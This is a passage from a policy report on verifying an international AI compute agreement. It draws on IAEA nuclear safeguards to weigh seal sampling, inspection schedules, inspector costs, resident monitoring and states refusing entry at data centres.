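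Keeping the public key secret can therefore help only if the operator never sees a message together with its signature. Sandia's second- and third-generation seals might qualify, because a hand-loaded key encrypts their messages. EDAS boxes don't, because their designers wanted the operator to check the signatures. The Axis cameras don't either, because they put the public key in the video file. The signing authority's public key is even harder to hide, because every seal that checks commands with it contains a copy, and an operator could extract it from one stolen seal. A seal that already shares a secret key with headquarters could use that key for a MAC, which would give better protection than a hidden public key. Hiding the public key makes sense only for a seal whose firmware nobody can change before the next visit and whose public key has never been exposed.

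### Plans for safeguards equipment

As of early December 2026, neither the IAEA nor any safeguards laboratory appears to have published a plan for moving field equipment to post-quantum cryptography. The closest is still the 2021 study by Gariazzo and colleagues. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 17 top priorities for outside support. They include new capabilities for future surveillance cameras and recovery from massive cyberattacks, but not post-quantum cryptography.

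The subject does come up at meetings. VCDNP's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2026) describes an April side event on quantum computing, encryption and other technologies, with an IAEA official on the panel. The programme of the IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026* includes remote data transmission and information security. The agency may well have an unpublished plan, since it has little reason to tell operators which of its devices are weakest. An AI inspectorate that hopes to use nuclear safeguards equipment should ask to see any such plan before buying.

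## What it costs to replace remote readings with visits

If an inspectorate can't give its devices new keys in time, it has to send people to read the devices. The IAEA has sent inspectors to nuclear sites for decades and counts the days they spend there, so its records give a first idea of the cost.

### The IAEA's workload

The 2018 figures come from an IAEA brochure (2020), and the 2023 figures from an IAEA fact sheet. For 2024, the IAEA reports more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 places, about the same as in 2023.

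| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities and other locations | 1,314 | 1,367 |
| Seals | 24,800 | 26,000 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,563 | 1,376 |
| Facilities with remote monitoring | 137 | 165 |
| Field verifications | 3,011 | 3,136 |
| Days in the field | 13,612 | 14,302 |
| Regular budget | €138.6 million | €162 million |
| Extra contributions | €18.9 million | €28 million |

The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) includes travel and rest in its count of days in the field. If the IAEA's core group of over 275 inspectors did all the work, each would average about 52 of these days a year.

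The IAEA reports that it verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. The lower figure of 17,000 for the same year may cover only seals that were returned to Vienna. On the higher count, it would take 14 data centres instead of nine, each with 2,000 rack openings a year, to use more seals than the IAEA verifies worldwide.

With remote transmission, inspectors don't have to collect data at the site, and headquarters can notice a failing device early, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The report doesn't estimate the saving, and it can't be worked out from the totals above. The number of remotely monitored facilities rose by 20 per cent between 2018 and 2023, yet inspectors spent about 4.5 field days per verification in both years. But the amount of nuclear material under safeguards also grew by 11 per cent, so inspectors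 might have needed many more days without the remote data.

If the IAEA stopped trusting all its remote readings and made one extra visit a month to each of the 165 facilities, it would add 1,980 visits. At the same 4.5 days each, they would take about 9,000 field days, or 63 per cent of the 2023 total. The real number would probably be lower, because inspectors could combine some visits and because EOSS seals, which authenticate their data with secret keys, might keep working. However, the IAEA has begun to replace EOSS with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, already in use at eight facilities in four states. "Asymmetric" is another word for public-key, so the new seal, unlike EOSS, may well depend on signatures.

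### How many seals inspectors have to check

Inspectors don't have to check every seal to have a good chance of finding one that someone has opened. If a site has N seals, the operator has opened d of them, and inspectors check n at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every opened seal they check.

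If the operator has opened 10 of 1,000 seals, inspectors who check a random sample of 258 have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one opened seal. The probability that the first opened seal is outside the sample is 742/1,000. If it is, the probability that the second is also outside is 741/999, and so on down to 733/991 for the tenth. Multiplying these ten fractions gives a probability of 0.0498 that the sample misses all ten. With a sample of 257, the chance of finding one would be just under 95 per cent.

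If a check misses 20 per cent of openings, the same sample of 258 gives only a 90 per cent chance of detection. To get back to 95 per cent, the inspectors need 323 checks, which is roughly 258 divided by 0.8.

| Seals opened, out of 1,000 | Checks needed for 95 per cent, if reliable | Checks needed, if each misses 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | Impossible |
| 5 | 450 | 563 |
| 10 | 258 | 323 |
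| 100 | 29 | 36 |

Finding a single opened seal by sampling takes nearly as much work as checking every seal, and with unreliable checks even a full inspection finds it only 80 per cent of the time. The last column also assumes that the misses are independent. If the operator always reseals the same way, and there is a 20 per cent chance that inspectors can never recognise the traces, no number of checks will raise the probability of detection above 80 per cent. The inspectors would do better to examine some seals differently, for instance by taking a few apart in a laboratory.

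Pooling sites helps only against an operator who cheats on a larger scale. Across 50 data centres with 500 sealed racks each, inspectors would need about 300 checks to find an opened seal if 1 per cent of the 25,000 had been opened, but nearly 6,500 if only ten had.

The choice of which seals to check also has to stay secret until the inspectors arrive at the rack. An operator who sees the list the evening before can repair the damage on just those racks, or invent a fault that keeps the inspectors away from them.

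Guarding a whole area instead of each container can reduce the number of checks. The IAEA describes a laser curtain that detects anyone entering a storage area. By the end of 2024 it had installed the curtain at five facilities in four states as an alternative to sealing casks one by one. In a data hall, technicians would cross such a curtain every day, and its reports would need authentication, as a seal's do.

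### How late the inspectors are

A sample of 323 seals may be large enough, but the inspection may still come too late. A cheating operator opens the rack as soon as the inspectors have left, so with monthly visits it has almost 30 days before they find the opening. If the opening happened at a random moment, the average delay would be half the time between visits, or 15 days.

If visits are unannounced, the operator can't gain time by starting a violation just after a team leaves. Suppose the inspectorate draws lots every morning, with a 1 in 30 chance of sending a team. The average wait for the next visit is then 30 days, even if the last team left an hour ago. This is twice the average wait with regular visits every 30 days, but it is the same whenever the operator starts.

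Which schedule is better depends on how long the forbidden activity takes and whether it leaves a trace. The table gives the chance that inspectors arrive during the activity if the operator starts right after a visit.

| Length of the activity | Regular visits every 30 days | Random visits, 1 in 30 each day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0 | 10 per cent |
| 10 days | 0 | 29 per cent |
| 45 days | Certain | 78 per cent |
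| 90 days | Certain | 95 per cent |

The inspectorate would do better to keep regular visits and add random ones than to visit once in every calendar month on a random day. The monthly scheme caps the wait between visits at about two months, but it lets the operator predict when no one will come. If the team comes on the 5th, the operator knows that nobody will return before the 1st of the next month.

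In nuclear safeguards, the interval between inspections depends on how fast a state could turn diverted material into a weapon. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month. An AI inspectorate would need similar goals, some of them short, because technicians can unplug a server and wheel it out within an hour. Training takes longer, but a run could still fit between monthly visits. About 2,000 H100 chips, which could run on the 3 MW that went missing in the substation example, perform roughly 7 × 10²² operations a day at 40 per cent of their peak speed. They would finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 14 or 15 days. If inspectors came at regular monthly intervals, the operator could complete the run between visits. With random visits at the same average rate, the operator would have about a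 61 per cent chance of finishing unseen.

If a server is removed, inspectors can still notice the gap a month later and, if the agreement allows it, demand the server's return. Nobody can recall a trained model, because the operator can copy it to another country in minutes. Inspectors who find evidence late may be able to justify a penalty, but they can't undo the training.

Random visits also lose much of their value if the operator learns of them early. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice under the IAEA's additional protocol, an agreement that widens their access, and as little as two hours for another building on a site where they are already working. In 24 hours an operator could stop a training run, erase the obvious records and reconnect the cables. Teams that need a visa for each trip would give even more warning.

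### A budget for 50 data centres

Suppose an agreement covers 50 data centres. If four inspectors spend three days at each site every month, the inspections take 50 × 12 × 4 × 3 = 7,200 person-days a year. If two inspectors are at each site around the clock, working eight-hour shifts, the inspections take 50 × 2 × 3 × 365 = 109,500 person-days a year.

The monthly team has 96 working hours per visit. If a seal takes ten minutes to examine, checking all 500 racks would take 83 hours and leave little time for cameras and meters. Checking a random sample of about 130 racks would take 22 hours and, if ten seals had been opened, would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

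Adding a day of travel each way brings the first plan to 12,000 person-days, or 84 per cent of the IAEA's field days worldwide. The second plan takes about nine times as many days but only about twice as many inspectors. The first needs about 230 travelling inspectors if each spends 52 days a year in the field, the IAEA average, and the second needs about 500 residents if each works 220 shifts a year. Travelling inspectors also prepare visits and evaluate results between trips, so with more help at headquarters, fewer of them could do the same fieldwork.

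A day in the field is harder to price. Dividing the IAEA's regular budget for 2023 by its field days gives about €11,300. That average covers the whole safeguards department, including laboratories, satellite images and staff who never travel, so one extra day would cost much less. In fiscal 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charged the companies it regulates $317 an hour for its professional staff, or $2,536 for an eight-hour day. The last column uses that rate and leaves out air fares and housing.

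| Plan | Person-days a year | At the IAEA average | At the US hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits, including travel days | 12,000 | €136 million | $30 million |
| Two inspectors around the clock | 109,500 | €1,240 million | $278 million |

The US rate is probably the better guide for the round-the-clock plan, because a night shift doesn't need a second laboratory. At that rate, permanent inspectors would cost about $5.6 million per site each year. A site with 72 MW of computing equipment could hold 48,000 H100s, which would have cost around $1.5 billion at 2025 prices. The inspectors would add about 0.4 per cent of that each year, which the owner of such a site could afford.

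Trained inspectors may be scarcer than money. The IAEA reports that 11 new inspectors completed its six-month introductory course in the year to June 2025, and another 11 started it. At 22 a year, training 500 would take nearly 23 years. A new inspectorate could run larger classes, but the IAEA also depends on member states to lend it nuclear facilities for practice, and an AI inspectorate would need data centres willing to do the same. It would have to start recruiting well before anyone announced that signatures could be forged.

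New devices would cost little compared with these sums. In June 2025 the IAEA had about 55,600 pieces of equipment on its register, which together had cost over €259 million, or about €4,700 each. If each of the 50 sites needs 500 seals, 40 cameras and 20 boxes for copying meter data, the inspectorate has to buy 28,000 devices. At the IAEA's average they would cost about €130 million, or €13 million a year over ten years. The total is roughly the cost of one year of monthly visits at the IAEA's average cost per day. Attaching the devices, at half an hour each, would take another 1,750 person-days as a one-time task.

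The average is crude because the register covers everything from seals to laboratory instruments, and it excludes the cost of designing a new device and having outsiders try to defeat it. The devices would also still need visits. If inspectors examined the housings four times a year, the visits would take 4,000 person-days a year, including travel. Devices and visits together would cost about €58 million a year at the IAEA's average day rate, compared with €136 million for monthly visits alone. At the US rate, the two options would cost about the same after including air fares and repairs.

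However, monthly visits don't replace a remote seal. A seal that reports every hour can reveal an opening within the hour, and only permanent staffing comes close to that. New devices are far cheaper than permanent staffing at either rate.

The IAEA seems to have reached a similar conclusion about its own work. It already uses software to sort surveillance pictures at seven Canadian facilities, which greatly reduces the time inspectors spend on the pictures. It describes a growing workload and strained budgets, and lists wider use of remote data transmission among its priorities. As that use grows, a break in the digital signatures would leave more readings to replace with visits, and the IAEA would have few spare inspectors to make them.

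### Inspectors who live at the site

Permanent inspectors have worked in more sensitive places than data centres. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It allowed each side to keep up to 30 inspectors at one missile plant on the other's territory. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, in Russia, and the Soviets at Magna, in Utah, from 1988 to 2001.

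The Americans had to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one with a very similar first stage. They watched the gate, patrolled the perimeter, measured anything large enough to hold a missile, and could X-ray some of the canisters. In March 1990, during a dispute over how the X-ray machine should work, the plant shipped missiles unscanned. The inspectors couldn't prevent this, but they and Washington knew about it at once.

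Monitoring at Votkinsk continued under a later treaty, START, until it expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, dropped the permanent monitors and allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They mostly work ordinary hours but also make some checks at night and on weekends, and they can enter the control room without an appointment. The commission moves them to another plant after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff they oversee.

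| Model | Inspectors per site | For 50 sites | Yearly cost at the US rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents at US power plants | 2 or more | From 100 | From $56 million |
| Two inspectors around the clock | About 10 | About 500 | $278 million |
| INF portal | Up to 30 | Up to 1,500 | Up to $837 million |

Monitoring an INF portal took so many people because the team had to guard a perimeter, run its own equipment and manage its own camp in a closed town. A data centre is usually easier to reach and has fewer gates. But two resident inspectors working office hours would leave it unwatched for most of the week, and an operator could cheat while they were away.

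American meat inspection is a closer model for rack repairs. A slaughterhouse may not operate unless a federal inspector is present, and the government employs roughly 7,000 inspectors for more than 6,000 plants. An agreement on AI could likewise bar technicians from opening a rack unless a resident inspector is watching. Two inspectors could easily cover a site with 500 racks and five or six repairs a day. The inspectorate would no longer have to decide from abroad whether an "open" message came from a repair or a theft.

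### Secrets, safety and refused entry

An inspector in a data hall can learn things that have nothing to do with the agreement. The layout of the network may be a trade secret, and the labels on the racks may name customers. A resident inspector could also infer from louder fans when a company had started a large training run. For a listed company or a military customer, that alone could be valuable information. The operator will also worry that an inspector with a cable could copy a model or leave something behind.

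Nuclear inspectors handle such conflicts through managed access. The operator may cover equipment, switch off screens or choose the inspectors' route, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. At a data centre, this could mean putting panels over the network equipment while leaving the seals visible. Every restriction gives a cheating operator somewhere to hide things, so the parties would have to agree on the restrictions in advance. Remote devices create fewer of these conflicts, since the operator can examine a seal before installation and limit what it sends.

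Visits also expose people to risks that don't affect devices in the same way. In 2022, IAEA staff spent 271 days in quarantine. Fighting in Ukraine has restricted access to nuclear sites since 2022. Cameras, electronic seals and remote transmission have helped the IAEA keep continuity of knowledge there, which is unbroken evidence that nothing relevant has changed since the last direct check. The IAEA reports that these systems were available more than 99.9 per cent of the time across all its sites. If the operator could forge these systems' readings, the IAEA would lose its remote evidence where visits are hardest.

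A state can also keep inspectors out without violence, for example by using its right to reject individual inspectors. In 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors, which the IAEA says directly and seriously affected its work, particularly at enrichment plants. A government that wanted to weaken visits to its data centres could reject the few inspectors who understood the network equipment, or take weeks to process their visas.

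States can also refuse inspectors entirely. North Korea has admitted none since April 2009, so the IAEA has had to rely on satellite images and open sources. In December 2023 it could see warm water flowing from a reactor's cooling system but couldn't confirm what was happening inside. In March 2026, the IAEA (2026) said its inspectors had gone more than eight months without access to Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium, which they are supposed to check monthly. Iran had still been admitting them to facilities unaffected by the June 2025 attacks, but all field verification in the country stopped in February 2026, the IAEA reported in June 2026. Iran had argued that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards legally untenable, according to another IAEA report. An agreement that relies on visits therefore needs a rule for what happens when a state refuses them, even for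 reasons that other states find plausible.

Devices don't solve this problem, because a state that can refuse entry to inspectors can also remove their cameras. In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The following year it let the agency put cameras in workshops that make centrifuge parts, but withheld the recordings. As a result, the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

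When continuity is lost, inspectors have to start a new count. To be 95 per cent confident of detecting whether at least 16 chips were missing from a data centre with 48,000, they would have to pick about 8,200 at random and look for each one. At two minutes per chip, that would take 34 person-days, and much more if technicians had to pull out servers to reach the serial numbers. The operator also loses money whenever a rack has to be shut down for the count.

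Even if all 48,000 chips are in place, the inspectorate can't tell what they computed during the gap. A nuclear inspectorate has a somewhat easier task, because the physical material still exists afterwards and inspectors can learn part of its history from its composition. After a signature break, an AI inspectorate could limit the damage by sending someone quickly to shorten the gap, or by using another source, such as the running total on the substation meter, to narrow down what the chips could have done during it.

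### Whether a few random visits would deter cheating

The inspectorate might be able to reduce these costs by making far fewer visits. It doesn't need to catch every violation if the operator expects to lose more from a violation than it gains. The IAEA describes its mission as deterring the spread of nuclear weapons through the risk of early detection. It also considers better randomisation, together with advanced technology, key to making safeguards effective and efficient.

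The inspectorate could instead make only 120 visits a year to the 50 data centres, chosen at random. Including travel, this would take 2,400 person-days, a fifth of the monthly plan's total. Each site would average 2.4 visits a year, with less than a 1 per cent chance of a visit on any given day. If an operator broke the rules at one site for a whole year, the chance of a visit to that site would be about 91 per cent. The chance of at least one visit while rules were being broken would be about 60 per cent if the operator used ten sites for two weeks each.

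A single two-week training run at one site has only about a 9 per cent chance of coinciding with a visit. A covert adversary of the kind Cankaya describes would be deterred only if its loss from being caught were more than 11 times its gain from the run. If inspectors would fail to recognise the run one time in five, the loss would have to be about 14 times the gain. Random visits at the monthly rate would reduce the multiple of 11 to less than three.

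Whether a state faces such a loss depends on the other parties. For a company, losing access to chips might cost many times what one forbidden run could earn. But if a government expects the run to give it a lasting military advantage, its rivals may be unable to credibly threaten a penalty large enough to deter it. Such a government could also refuse entry when a site it needs to hide is randomly selected for a visit, since the penalty for refusing may be milder than the penalty for proven cheating.

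New START's short-notice inspections cost far less than permanent monitors would have, but they were easy to halt. For nine years, 18 inspections a year gave each side direct evidence about the other's nuclear forces. The pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and they had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.
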